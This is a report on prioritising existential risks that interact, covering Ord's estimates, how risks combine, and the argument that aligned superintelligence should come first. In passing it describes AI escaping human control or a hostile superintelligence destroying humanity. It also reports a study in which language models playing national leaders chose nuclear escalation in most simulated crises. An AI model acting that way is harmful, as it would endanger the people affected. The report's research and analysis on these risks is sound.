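# Prioritizing existential risks that interact, when solving one could solve the others

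## Existential risks, simple rankings and the ways risks interact

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. Researchers most often discuss AI that escapes human control, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change. Money and skilled people are limited, so funders and researchers have to choose which risks to work on. They usually compare the risks one at a time, by asking how likely each is and how much extra effort would reduce it. This works tolerably well for unrelated risks, but existential risks often affect each other, and some writers think that solving the risk from AI would mostly solve the rest.

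### Basic terms

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would therefore count, even if the population stayed at eight billion. Even a very large disaster can fall outside this definition. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that Covid-19 killed more than 25 million people, but he does not class it as an existential risk.

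Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it almost the same way in a paper on AI and national security, and report that AI researchers now anticipate such systems.

Aligned AI reliably does what its designers or humanity intend, but those two groups may want different things. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, an Effective Altruism Forum post (MichaelA, 2020), lists several things that "unaligned AI" might mean. An AI might not try to do what its operators want, or it might try but make a catastrophic mistake. It might also do what its operators want while they use it to seize power, in which case it is aligned with them but disastrous for everyone else. Any claim about what aligned AI would do for the world therefore has to specify whose intentions the AI follows.

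Background risk is the risk from everything other than the threat under consideration. For somebody working on pandemics, it includes the risks from AI and nuclear war.

The hazard rate, *m*, is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky explained why even a low rate matters in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. People who never aged and kept the death rate of a 15-year-old forever would still eventually die in an accident. If *m* stays constant, the chance of surviving *T* years is (1 − *m*)^*T*, so a species with an annual hazard of one in a million has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years.

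Marginal value is the gain from one more unit of effort, given what people already do. The first telescope that searches for dangerous asteroids finds the big, bright ones. A tenth telescope adds much less, even though asteroids are just as dangerous.

### How a simple ranking works

Other things equal, Bostrom wrote in 2002, a risk is more serious if it has a substantial probability and if human action can change that probability much. Written as a product, this becomes a method for ranking:

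value of extra effort on a risk = *p* × *V* × *r*

Here *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *V* is what humanity stands to lose, and *r* is the fraction of the risk that a fixed amount of extra effort, say a billion dollars, would remove. Since any existential catastrophe destroys most of what is at stake, people who make such rankings often treat *V* as equal for all of them and drop it. (This is a simplification. Extinction and a permanent dystopia are not obviously equally bad.)

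Suppose that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, engineered pandemics about 3.3 percent and nuclear war 0.1 percent. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that a billion dollars would remove 1 percent of the AI risk, 4 percent of the pandemic risk or 5 percent of the nuclear risk. Spending the money on AI would then reduce existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.13 for pandemics and 0.005 for nuclear war. Pandemics rank first, although AI is three times as likely to cause the catastrophe. Nuclear war ranks last, and the billion dollars would have to eliminate the nuclear risk completely to match the reduction from spending it on AI.

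The funder gives to the top item on the list until the easy gains run out and the marginal value of funding it falls to that of the next item, then funds both. Ord has suggested a rougher rule, which is to fund each risk in proportion to its size.

Effective altruists, who try to work out where money and careers do the most good, usually split the same calculation into importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is the good that comes from solving a given share of a problem. Tractability is the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar represents. Multiplying the three cancels the intermediate units and gives the good done per extra dollar. For example, a dollar is a hundred times larger as a share of a field that spends $10 million a year than of one that spends $1 billion. If the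 two problems are equally important, and doubling the resources of either field would solve the same share of its problem, the dollar does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field. Many writers also use "tractability" more loosely for *r*, the reduction that a given amount of extra effort produces, which already includes the effect of neglectedness.

Neglectedness can change quickly. The MacArthur Foundation supplied about 45 percent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, and then it withdrew. According to Ord, nuclear experts had to leave for other careers just when they were needed more than at any time in the previous three decades. Anyone who had ranked nuclear work low because others were funding it would have had to revise that ranking.

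### Ord's estimates and what has changed

The probabilities in the example come from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which surveyed the whole field and gave Ord's own estimates for the following hundred years. They remain a common starting point. The right-hand column shows how Ord thought each risk had changed by February 2024.

| Source of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate, 2020 | Ord's view of the change, 2024 |
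|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | mixed |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | mixed |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | no update |
| Other risks from human activity, such as nanotechnology and lasting dystopia | 1 in 50 | no update |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | up |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | down |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | no update |
| Total | 1 in 6 | no update |

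If the total risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, or about 0.18 percent a year, humanity would have roughly a 16 percent chance of lasting another thousand years.

Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Errors of that size could reverse the order of AI and engineered pandemics, since AI could be as low as 1 in 30 and pandemics as high as 1 in 10. Nuclear war would still rank well below AI, because three times 1 in 1,000 is only about a tenth of 1 in 30. MichaelA doubted that anyone could know these risks even to the nearest power of ten. If the estimates can be off by a factor of ten, AI and nuclear war could both be 1 in 100, and very little of the ranking is secure. He also pointed out that the figures measure only the scale of each risk, so they do not settle where a donor should give or what career someone should choose.

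In 2024 Ord declined to give new numbers, because he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and none had moved that far. His reasons for each change are more informative than its direction. Climate risk fell partly because emissions were heading for the lower half of the standard scenarios, and partly because the UN's climate panel narrowed its likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Ord notes that human action produced the first change, while the second was a discovery about how the planet already worked. This difference is important for a ranking because only the first change is evidence of what effort can achieve.

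Nuclear risk rose with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race, as the last major treaty limiting American and Russian warheads was due to expire in February 2026. On pandemics, Ord noted that several Covid vaccines arrived within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years, but that laboratories continued to make pathogens more dangerous, much as before. On AI, he thought the race between the largest technology companies was bad and governments' new interest was good. He was unsure how to judge the shift to language models, which were not agents pursuing goals of their own. He expected that people would be able to build agents out of them, and companies have since done so.

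### Four ways the ranking can fail

The product above treats each risk as if the others did not exist, which gives the wrong answer in at least four situations.

The value of reducing one existential risk depends on how large the others are. Preventing a pandemic in 2060, for example, has no lasting value if AI causes an existential catastrophe in 2045. Ord's figures show a trace of this interaction. His estimates for the separate risks add up to about 19 percent, but his estimate of the total is about 17 percent. Rounding may account for some of the gap, but simple addition also counts twice every future in which two catastrophes would have struck.

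Some risks make others more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would lower the barriers for people who want to cause a catastrophe, and that destabilising advances in AI could make war between great powers more likely. Ord explains that very few people want to release a catastrophic pathogen, but as the number who could do so grows, so does the chance that it includes one who would. A table with one row for AI and another for pandemics has no obvious place for a pandemic that someone causes with the help of AI. Anyone who leaves AI out of the pandemic row because it has its own row will understate the danger of pandemics and undervalue measures that keep dangerous biological knowledge out of AI models.

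The opposite case is a single measure that reduces several risks, which this report calls a shared solution. Giving up smoking protects the heart as well as the lungs, so a doctor who considered only lung cancer would recommend it too weakly. Ord describes a modest shared solution. Better filtration and germicidal ultraviolet light in offices and schools would work against natural and engineered pathogens, including new ones, and would also reduce colds and flu. Bostrom thought peace and international cooperation beneficial in almost every scenario. A ranking of risks leaves out such measures, and one that comes second or third against each risk may still be the best to fund.

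Finally, all the measures draw on one budget. A family with 10,000 dollars may rightly rank the roof as its most urgent repair, but fixing it could take the whole sum, when repairing the boiler and the wiring together would have cost the same and removed more danger. The family needs to compare whole sets of repairs. For existential risks, the budget includes trained researchers and the attention of governments, and attention may be the scarcest. Ord concluded from Covid that a common threat unites people for a few months before old divisions return, so whatever needs that unity has to happen quickly.

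### The claim that aligned AI should come first

Aligned superintelligence is the most ambitious shared solution proposed so far. The argument for putting it first is that somebody will probably build superintelligence eventually, so humanity can postpone that danger but cannot avoid it. If the system is aligned with humanity's interests, it could help prevent wars and pandemics and build defences against technologies that do not exist yet. On this view, work on alignment reduces most of the other risks as well as the risk from AI, while work on pandemics or nuclear war mainly reduces those risks. By Ord's estimates, about 7 of the 17 percentage points of total risk come from sources other than AI, and a simple ranking leaves out the effect of alignment work on them.

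Bostrom made most of this argument in 2002. He thought governments could seldom stop a feasible and profitable technology but could influence the order in which technologies arrive, and he wanted them to delay the dangerous ones and speed up the protective ones. He included superintelligence among those to speed up "because it would help diminish other risks". His main example was nanotechnology, meaning machines built atom by atom. He feared that somebody would release self-replicating machines that destroyed the biosphere before anyone had a defence. A superintelligence could advise on policy, and its faster research would shorten the dangerous interval between the weapon and the defence. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer if it came first. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy human brains into computers,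 which some people might consider a safer way to reach superintelligence.

A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) called superintelligence a gamble that humanity would probably have to take someday anyway, and said that success could reduce or eliminate other existential risks. Some readers took this as a reason to hurry. A later forum post, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* ("grey goo" is a mass of runaway nanomachines), quotes the 2002 passage and discusses it as an argument for rushing.

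Yudkowsky's version, in the 2008 chapter, concerns Friendly AI, his term for AI that keeps benevolent goals even while it improves itself. To decide which of two technologies should come first, he proposed asking whether each would help with the other. He argued that Friendly AI should help considerably with nanotechnology, but that nanotechnology would not help with Friendly AI and might hurt, because enormously powerful computers would make AI easier to build without making it easier to build safely. A civilisation that survived nanotechnology would still have to face AI, while one that succeeded with Friendly AI could use it to help with nanotechnology. He concluded that success with Friendly AI "should help solve nearly any other problem". All else being equal, he would rather humanity faced AI before any technology that carries a catastrophic risk and makes AI neither easier nor harder.

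In the same chapter, he calls smarter-than-human intelligence both the way to close humanity's "window of vulnerability" and "probably the single most dangerous risk we face". Much of his strategy also assumes that the first AI to pass some threshold of ability largely settles the future, because a hostile one can destroy humanity and a friendly one can stop hostile AIs from appearing or find another way to keep people safe.

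The Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, used the idea in its fundraising. *Other Existential Risks*, a forum post about the institute's position, interprets it as claiming that research on friendly AI, together with work against unsafe AI and for rational thought, was the best use of an organisation like itself, and that donors could reduce existential risk most cheaply by giving to it. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) then brought the argument to a much wider public and set out a preferred order of arrival for the main technologies. More recently, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers what it would mean to compress a century of discovery into a decade. Its list of what the last hundred years produced includes penicillin and satellite reconnaissance, but also biological weapons and the atomic bomb.

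These writers use "first" in different senses. Bostrom in 2002 was writing about which technology should arrive first, Yudkowsky about which challenge humanity should face first, and the Singularity Institute about where the next dollar should go. A person can accept one of these priorities and reject another. For example, someone who wants aligned superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology may still spend the next dollar on pandemics, if a pandemic could strike before anyone has built the AI.

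## How separate and linked risks combine into a total

Adding up the risks in a table gives roughly the right total when each risk is small and independent of the others. When risks are large or linked, the sum can be badly wrong, and so can any estimate of how much humanity would gain from removing one of them.

### Independent risks

Two risks are independent if learning that one catastrophe would happen gives no information about whether the other would. Humanity has to survive all of them, so the chances of survival multiply:

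*S* = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × ... × (1 − *p*ₙ)

*S* is the chance of surviving every risk on the list, and each *p* is the chance that a particular risk would destroy humanity's prospects if nothing else did so first. Removing a risk turns its factor into 1, which raises *S* by that risk's *p* times the chance of surviving all the others.

If two independent risks have probabilities of 10 percent and 90 percent, the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9 percent. Removing the smaller risk raises survival to 10 percent, a gain of one percentage point, while removing the larger raises it to 90 percent, a gain of 81 points. Removing the larger risk therefore gains 81 times as much, although that risk is only nine times as probable. Risks should be ranked by their odds rather than their probabilities, because the gain from removing a risk is *S* × *p*/(1 − *p*), where *S* is the chance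 of surviving all the risks and *p* is the probability of the one removed. The odds here are 9 to 1 for the larger risk and 1 to 9 for the smaller.

Two independent risks of 50 percent each leave a 25 percent chance of survival. Removing one raises that chance to 50 percent, and removing the other raises it to 100 percent, so the second removal adds twice as much as the first. Eliminating large independent risks therefore has increasing returns, whereas most charitable work has diminishing returns.

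Ord makes the same point about combining risks in an appendix to *The Precipice*, and notes that the effect is slight when every risk is close to zero. Most of his estimates are. If the risks are independent, they total 17.8 percent. Eliminating the risk from AI would then lower the total by 9.1 percentage points, and eliminating the risk from engineered pandemics would lower it by 2.8. That makes AI 3.2 times as important, instead of the 3 times implied by comparing the two estimates directly. The estimates are so uncertain that funders can ignore this difference.

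How risks combine matters more to people who are very pessimistic about one of them. If we count only AI and engineered pandemics, and put the risk from pandemics at 1 in 30, eliminating pandemics raises the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe by 3 percentage points when the risk from AI is 10 percent, but by only a third of a point when it is 90 percent. People who are pessimistic about AI therefore have reason to give pandemics lower priority, both because AI is the bigger threat and because it would ruin most of the futures that pandemic work saves.

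The same rule applies when risks are only partly reduced. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) describes a case in which humanity has a 4 percent chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40 percent chance of surviving another. Raising the 4 to 9 is better than raising the 40 to 80, because the chance of surviving both becomes 3.6 percent (9 percent of 40 percent) instead of 3.2 percent (4 percent of 80 percent). Most people would probably choose the 40-point improvement.

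The three researchers tested this kind of intuition on 2,072 people over several experiments. In the first, each participant acted as the head of an organisation with $100 million to divide among three independent risks, knowing how likely each disaster was and how far the money would reduce it. Participants spread the money more evenly than was optimal. They rightly gave more to risks that money could reduce cheaply, but responded too weakly to how poor the odds of survival were. In a simple model that Elga and colleagues fitted to the choices, the odds of survival had a weight of 0.97, compared with 3.63 for the best allocations. The weight on how much the money would achieve was much closer, at 2.39 compared with 2.98. Rewording the problem to emphasise survival did not remove the error.

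*The Worst-First Heuristic* (2022) proposes that people who need two independent events to go right tend to focus on the less likely one. This could be consistent with the Princeton experiment if people favour the worst risk, but not by enough. The experiment used probabilities from almost the whole range between 1 and 99 percent, where the error matters a lot. It matters less when both survival chances are high. At 90 and 99 percent, cutting the larger risk by one percentage point improves the overall chance of survival by only 10 percent more than cutting the smaller risk by the same amount.

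### Risks that strike in the same futures

There is no particular reason to expect existential risks to be independent, although the assumption is convenient. Governments that fail to control dangerous pathogens may fail to control dangerous AI for the same reasons. The two risks would then overlap, meaning that both catastrophes would happen in many of the same possible futures.

For two risks, the formula needs one more number, the probability *q* that both catastrophes would happen if neither prevented the other:

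*S* = 1 − *p*₁ − *p*₂ + *q*

Removing the first risk gains *p*₁ − *q*, because it saves only the futures in which the second would not have struck anyway. For two risks of 50 percent, the results range widely:

| How the two risks overlap | Chance of survival now | Gain from removing one | Gain from removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never strike in the same future | 0% | 50 points | 100 points |
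| They are independent | 25% | 25 points | 75 points |
| They always strike in the same futures | 50% | 0 points | 50 points |

The bottom row shows that overlap improves the present chance of survival, because both catastrophes would occur in some of the same futures. Overlap also makes work on a single risk less valuable. If the two risks coincide completely, a perfect vaccine programme would save nobody in the long run, since AI would cause an existential catastrophe in every future where the vaccine had worked.

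The table gives the right answer only if removing one risk leaves the other unchanged. Preventing one catastrophe may prevent both if it would have caused the other, and removing a cause they share may do the same. Suppose two 50 percent risks always occur together because both depend on whether governments can cooperate. Removing only one hazard would not improve the chance of avoiding catastrophe, but getting governments to cooperate could improve it by as much as 50 percentage points. To set priorities, a funder therefore needs to know why two disasters would occur together as well as how often.

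Yang and Sandberg (2022), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, suggest a common cause of several risks that people could work on. They treat AI safety, pandemics and nuclear war partly as problems of how groups process information scattered among their members, and argue that groups that do this better would be more resilient to many dangers. This is plausible, since a government that ignores expert advice on pandemics may also ignore it on AI. Making it a priority would require estimating how much a given improvement in group decisions reduces each risk.

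Nobody has measured how far existential risks overlap, and Ord's rounded total is too imprecise to reveal it.

### The parallel with competing causes of death

The same arithmetic has long been familiar in medicine. A child with a 40 percent chance of dying from tetanus and an independent 40 percent chance of dying from measles has a 36 percent chance of surviving both. Preventing tetanus raises that chance to 60 percent, a gain of 24 points. If measles has already been prevented, the same tetanus vaccine raises the chance of surviving from 60 to 100 percent, a gain of 40 points.

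Risks can also be linked through people's behaviour. In *Health investment complementarities under competing risks*, the economists Dow, Philipson and colleagues (1997) argue that because a person can die only once, people have little reason to protect themselves against one cause of death if another is likely to kill them first. When a public programme removes the most immediate danger, they have more reason to protect themselves against the others. Data from the United Nations' vaccination programme gave evidence of this effect between causes of death that were linked by behaviour, not biology.

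Judging a health programme only by the disease it targets can therefore significantly underestimate its effect. Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin argued this about vaccination, malaria prevention and cancer research in *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (1999). The result does not hold for every kind of health spending. The economist Chang worked out conditions under which health investments reinforce each other, and found that some can become substitutes when those conditions fail. For example, a person with a good drug for high blood pressure might see less need to exercise.

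The same arithmetic applies directly to existential risks. The behavioural effect is less certain because humanity doesn't make decisions as a single patient would. Each person bears only a tiny share of the cost of preventing extinction and receives only a tiny share of the benefit.

In theory, fear of one existential risk could weaken efforts against the others. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models purely selfish people, who discount the future because they might not live to see it. How much they discount depends on the risk of death they perceive, whatever the real risk, and it makes no difference whether they would die alone or with everyone else. Someone who becomes convinced that AI may end humanity within twenty years would therefore care less about the climate in sixty years. As people grew more impatient, they would invest less in prevention, which could raise the risk further and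 make it harder to return to a safe path. The model assumes people are selfish, and those who care about later generations for their own sake may instead try harder. A study could test the prediction by checking whether people become more impatient when they raise their estimate of extinction risk.

### Risk factors

Tables of existential risk do not usually list great-power war separately, except as nuclear war. Most great-power wars would leave survivors who could rebuild. But a war could lead governments to deploy untested AI, restart biological weapons programmes and abandon agreements that protect everyone. Ord calls something like this a risk factor because it raises existential risk even if it would not destroy humanity's potential by itself.

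The size of a risk factor is the difference between current total risk and total risk without the factor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a great-power war has a 20 percent chance of happening this century, and that total existential risk is 30 percent if it happens and 14 percent if it does not. Total risk is then 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 14, or 17.2 percent. Making war impossible would cut this to 14 percent, a reduction of 3.2 percentage points. On Ord's estimates, that is about as much as eliminating engineered pandemics would achieve, and over thirty times the existential risk from nuclear war.

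The rows for AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons already include these 3.2 points, because estimates for those rows should allow for the possibility of war. Adding a row for war would count the same catastrophes twice. Risk factors such as war therefore need a separate list that shows how much total risk would fall without each one.

The example also assumes that war causes the extra danger. If war and reckless AI development both result from distrust between governments, stopping a particular war might leave much of the extra risk in place. Peacekeeping would then reduce the risk by less than the 16-point difference between the two kinds of future.

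### A second disaster in a weakened society

Some combinations of disasters are dangerous because the first destroys the means of coping with the second. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) analyzes an example involving solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere.

The method is cheap, at perhaps several billion dollars a year, and could be ready in about ten years. But the particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within about five years, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If the replacement stopped, temperatures would rise towards what they would have been without the particles. In computer simulations, temperatures rise by around 2°C per decade, ten times the rate of warming when the three researchers wrote. The longer greenhouse gas emissions had continued while the particles were in use, the worse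 this warming would be.

As long as society functions, everyone has a strong reason to keep replenishing the particles. But a pandemic or nuclear war could make that impossible, and the survivors would then face very rapid warming while trying to grow food without modern industry. At worst, according to Baum and colleagues, this could cause human extinction, even though humanity might have survived either disaster alone.

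Whether to use geoengineering therefore depends on risks unrelated to the climate. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that society has a 5 percent chance of collapsing while geoengineering is in use, and that the rebound would add 20 percentage points to the chance that the collapse is permanent. Geoengineering then adds 1 percentage point of existential risk, so it reduces total risk only if the warming it prevents would have added more than that. Because nuclear weapons make collapse more likely, they could make geoengineering a bad policy even if it would look safe without them.

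The scenario requires a particular kind of collapse. It has to stop every country that could send up the particles for long enough that the existing particles fall out, while leaving enough people alive for the rebound to matter. If one capable country recovered within a year or two, it could resume the work. This makes the double catastrophe less likely, but the paper's practical suggestions do not depend on its being likely. They are to cut emissions, so that there is less warming to hide, and to build communities that could feed themselves through a global disaster. In *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, Tang and Kemp (2024) returned to solar geoengineering as a case study in how a remedy for one danger can create others, and thought its lessons would apply elsewhere in research on catastrophic risk.

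Two disasters can also partly cancel out. Baum and colleagues mention a nuclear winter that arrives during severe global warming and leaves average temperatures more moderate than either would alone. A measure against one risk can also raise or lower another. Nuclear power reduces emissions but can help nuclear weapons spread, while food stores protect against almost any disaster that ruins harvests.

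### What climate models show about cascades

Climate science has the most developed models of how one large failure leads to another. A tipping element is a part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, that can shift, possibly irreversibly, into a different state when warming passes a threshold. Tipping elements affect each other. Meltwater from Greenland, for example, can weaken the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. A weaker circulation cools Greenland and helps preserve its ice.

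In *Interacting tipping elements increase risk of climate domino effects under global warming*, Wunderling, Donges and colleagues (2021) simulated four tipping elements: the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, the Atlantic circulation and the Amazon rainforest. Since nobody knows the exact thresholds or link strengths, they ran about 3.7 million simulations across the plausible ranges. With warming of up to 2°C, at least one element tipped in 61 percent of them. The next table shows the results when they capped the strength of the links, on a scale where 1 makes the links as important as an element's own dynamics.

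| Maximum strength of the links | Nothing tips | One element tips | Two tip together | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 39% | 56% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 31% | 15% | 14% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 39% | 22% | 21% | 15% | 3% |

Stronger links changed how many elements tipped together but hardly affected how often any tipped at all. The cascades usually began with an ice sheet, because ice sheets have low thresholds and can tip without influence from other elements. The Atlantic circulation often passed the disturbance on.

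How much such links affect existential risk depends on whether humanity could survive the first disaster. Once a hostile superintelligence has killed everyone, it no longer matters that its arrival also made nuclear war more likely. But if a war leaves billions alive, most of the existential risk may come from the disasters that follow. Links therefore matter most for disasters that humanity could survive one at a time, such as wars, famines and ordinary pandemics, which tend to rank near the bottom of lists of existential risks.

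A newer model, presented in *A risk assessment framework for interacting tipping elements* (Bara, Wunderling and Barfuss, 2026), attaches probabilities to the links between eight tipping elements and the El Niño cycle. Each is either healthy or degraded, and its yearly chance of collapsing depends on the temperature and the state of its neighbours. A neighbour that makes collapse more likely multiplies that chance by 1 + *aD*, where *a* is the strength of the link and *D* is the probability that the neighbour has collapsed. With a strength of 10 and a 30 percent chance that the neighbour has collapsed, the yearly chance becomes four times as high. A neighbour that makes collapse less likely divides the chance in the same way.

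In the highest-emission scenarios, the links raised the risk of a degraded Atlantic circulation by 10 to 15 percentage points on average after 2100, and by up to 18. They lowered the risk to Greenland by up to 2 points over the same period, because a failing circulation cools it. If warming held steady above 2°C for thousands of years, this cooling could lower Greenland's risk by 10 to 20 points. The 2024 literature review *Climate tipping point interactions and cascades* also found that many of the known links are destabilising, and that cascades are possible over centuries to millennia even if warming stays between 1.5 and 2°C.

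These percentages are not ordinary forecasts. The 61 percent, for example, is a share of simulations that gave equal weight to every threshold within a plausible range, and Wunderling and colleagues described their model as a way of generating hypotheses. Much of the information about the links came from asking experts how far the collapse of one element would raise or lower the chance of another. Researchers can ask experts the same question about other risks, and have done so for AI and pandemics.

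### Whether AI raises biological and nuclear risk

In a study published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the yearly chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent without further advances in AI, and at 1.5 percent, five times as high, if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. The experts thought that safeguards on AI models, together with screening of synthetic DNA orders, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4 percent.

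Many of the experts had expected AI to need years to reach that level, but a model available in 2025 already had. On the test, the *Virology Capabilities Test* by Götting and colleagues (2025), expert virologists correctly answered about 22 percent of the questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent.

An AI model that answers test questions well does not necessarily help someone in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent several weeks attempting laboratory tasks relevant to work with viruses. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks.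 The researchers combined the results from these tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

AI appears to help more with planning. When Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported a small trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Participants with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that the model needed stronger protections, so it applied them.

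The laboratory trial is the best evidence on what novices could do with the AI of mid-2025, and it suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle. It is weaker evidence about the present because models have improved a great deal since then. It also did not test people who had laboratory training. The fivefold increase is a median judgement about an event that has never happened in that form. Multiplying Ord's 1 in 30 by five would be a mistake, because the increase concerns epidemics far smaller than an existential catastrophe, and because Ord was estimating the risk over a whole century and presumably already allowed for some technological progress.

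Evidence about nuclear risk is thinner. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) had three leading language models play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games. This is a good reason not to give such models authority over nuclear weapons. It is weaker evidence about the likelihood of war, because no government is known to have given a language model that role, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could also raise the risk indirectly, by giving leaders less time to decide or by making a country fear that its rival could find and destroy its missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues had such dangers in mind when they warned about destabilising advances. These arguments are reasonable, but nobody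 has measured how much, if at all, AI raises the risk in these ways.

Even when the link between two risks is well measured, adding the risks together can count the same catastrophe twice. Suppose AI accounts for 10 points of existential risk and pandemics for 3, and 1 point in each figure is the same event, a pandemic that someone could cause only with the help of AI. Total risk is then about 12 points, not 13. Eliminating all pandemics would still reduce the total by 3 points, and eliminating all danger from AI would reduce it by 10, because either would prevent the shared event.

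### The criticism that lists of hazards miss systemic risk

Some researchers think such corrections do not go far enough. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp criticised the field for focusing on particular hazards and neglecting what makes societies vulnerable to them. Disaster researchers commonly distinguish between a hazard, the number of people exposed to it, and how badly it would hurt them. An earthquake that kills thousands in a city of weak brick houses may kill hardly anyone in a city with strict building rules. A table that lists only earthquakes and storms would give no reason to change the building rules, although better buildings might save more lives than work on any single hazard.

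Eight years earlier, Baum and colleagues had objected to studying catastrophes in isolation. More recent work on "polycrisis" develops a similar idea. *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024) describes how slow stresses and sudden shocks can entangle crises in several global systems, so that together they do more harm than they would separately. For instance, a financial crash could weaken the governments that have to deal with a food shortage, and the shortage could then start a war. Perhaps nobody would have listed any of these events as an existential risk.

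The main difficulty is quantifying the links between risks. Seven risks have 42 possible one-way links between pairs, not counting combinations of three. Even for physical systems, experts sometimes disagree about whether a link is harmful. For example, the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet could strengthen or weaken the Atlantic circulation. Bara and colleagues left out two of the 19 links in their source because they found no reasonable way to quantify them. Links through politics and public opinion are much harder to study than physical links such as meltwater.

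Motivated reasoning is also a danger, because with enough guesses about how risks are linked, people could produce a ranking that supports the work they already favour. Someone who wants nuclear war ranked first can stress how much it would weaken humanity against every other risk, while someone who prefers AI can point to its higher direct probability.

However, omitting a link amounts to guessing that its effect is zero, which for great-power war is almost certainly wrong. Baum and colleagues recommend detailed scenarios, each describing one plausible sequence of events without claiming that it is likely. Scenarios are good at uncovering overlooked links, as in the geoengineering case. But they do not show which link is the largest, and a vivid story can make an improbable sequence seem likely. Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide* acknowledges that catastrophes are difficult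 to study together because each is already complicated on its own.

A funder could avoid estimating all 42 links by choosing the few conditions that affect most of the rows, such as war between great powers, and asking forecasters to estimate total risk with and without each one. These estimates would be rough, as are those in the original table.

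## How a solution that removes later risks changes the ranking

The formulas for combining risks give the same weight to preventing a pandemic in ten years as to preventing one in ninety. This would be wrong if an aligned superintelligence arrived in between and protected humanity from most later catastrophes. Work on pandemics would then matter mainly for the years before the AI arrived.

### Bostrom's preferred order of arrival

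In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumed that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually develop every important capability that is technically possible. He compared research to pouring sand into a box. The person pouring decides where the sand piles up first, but the whole box fills in the end.

Bostrom thought that a well-built superintelligence would protect people from natural hazards and make fewer mistakes with new technologies than humans would. If it also gave the world a single authority, it could end wars and technology races. The order in which technologies arrive matters because, as he argued in 2002, superintelligence would make nanotechnology safer, but nanotechnology would not do the same for superintelligence. Humanity would therefore have to survive both risks if nanotechnology came first, but only the risk from superintelligence if superintelligence came first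 and went well.

The argument mainly concerns transition risks, which Bostrom calls step risks. These are the one-off risks of passing through a change, such as the invention of a new technology. His example is a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger. A state risk, by contrast, accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition. Humanity's risk from asteroids is of this kind, as is the risk to a soldier who keeps his head above the parapet.

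*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) applies this distinction to Ord's estimates. The state risks, including nuclear war, climate change and natural hazards, total only about 0.003 percent a year. The transition risks from technologies other than AI total about 8 percent over the century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. Nearly all the risk that an early superintelligence could remove therefore comes from other new technologies.

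With these figures, the chance of survival is 90 percent if AI comes first and an aligned AI removes all the other transition risks. If every other dangerous technology comes first, the chance is 0.92 × 0.9, or about 83 percent, which is 7 percentage points lower.

The chance of survival can be higher if AI comes first, even if AI is the larger danger. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. With that figure, the chance of survival is 50 percent if AI comes first and 46 percent if it comes last. Bostrom likewise thought there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it were the riskiest technology.

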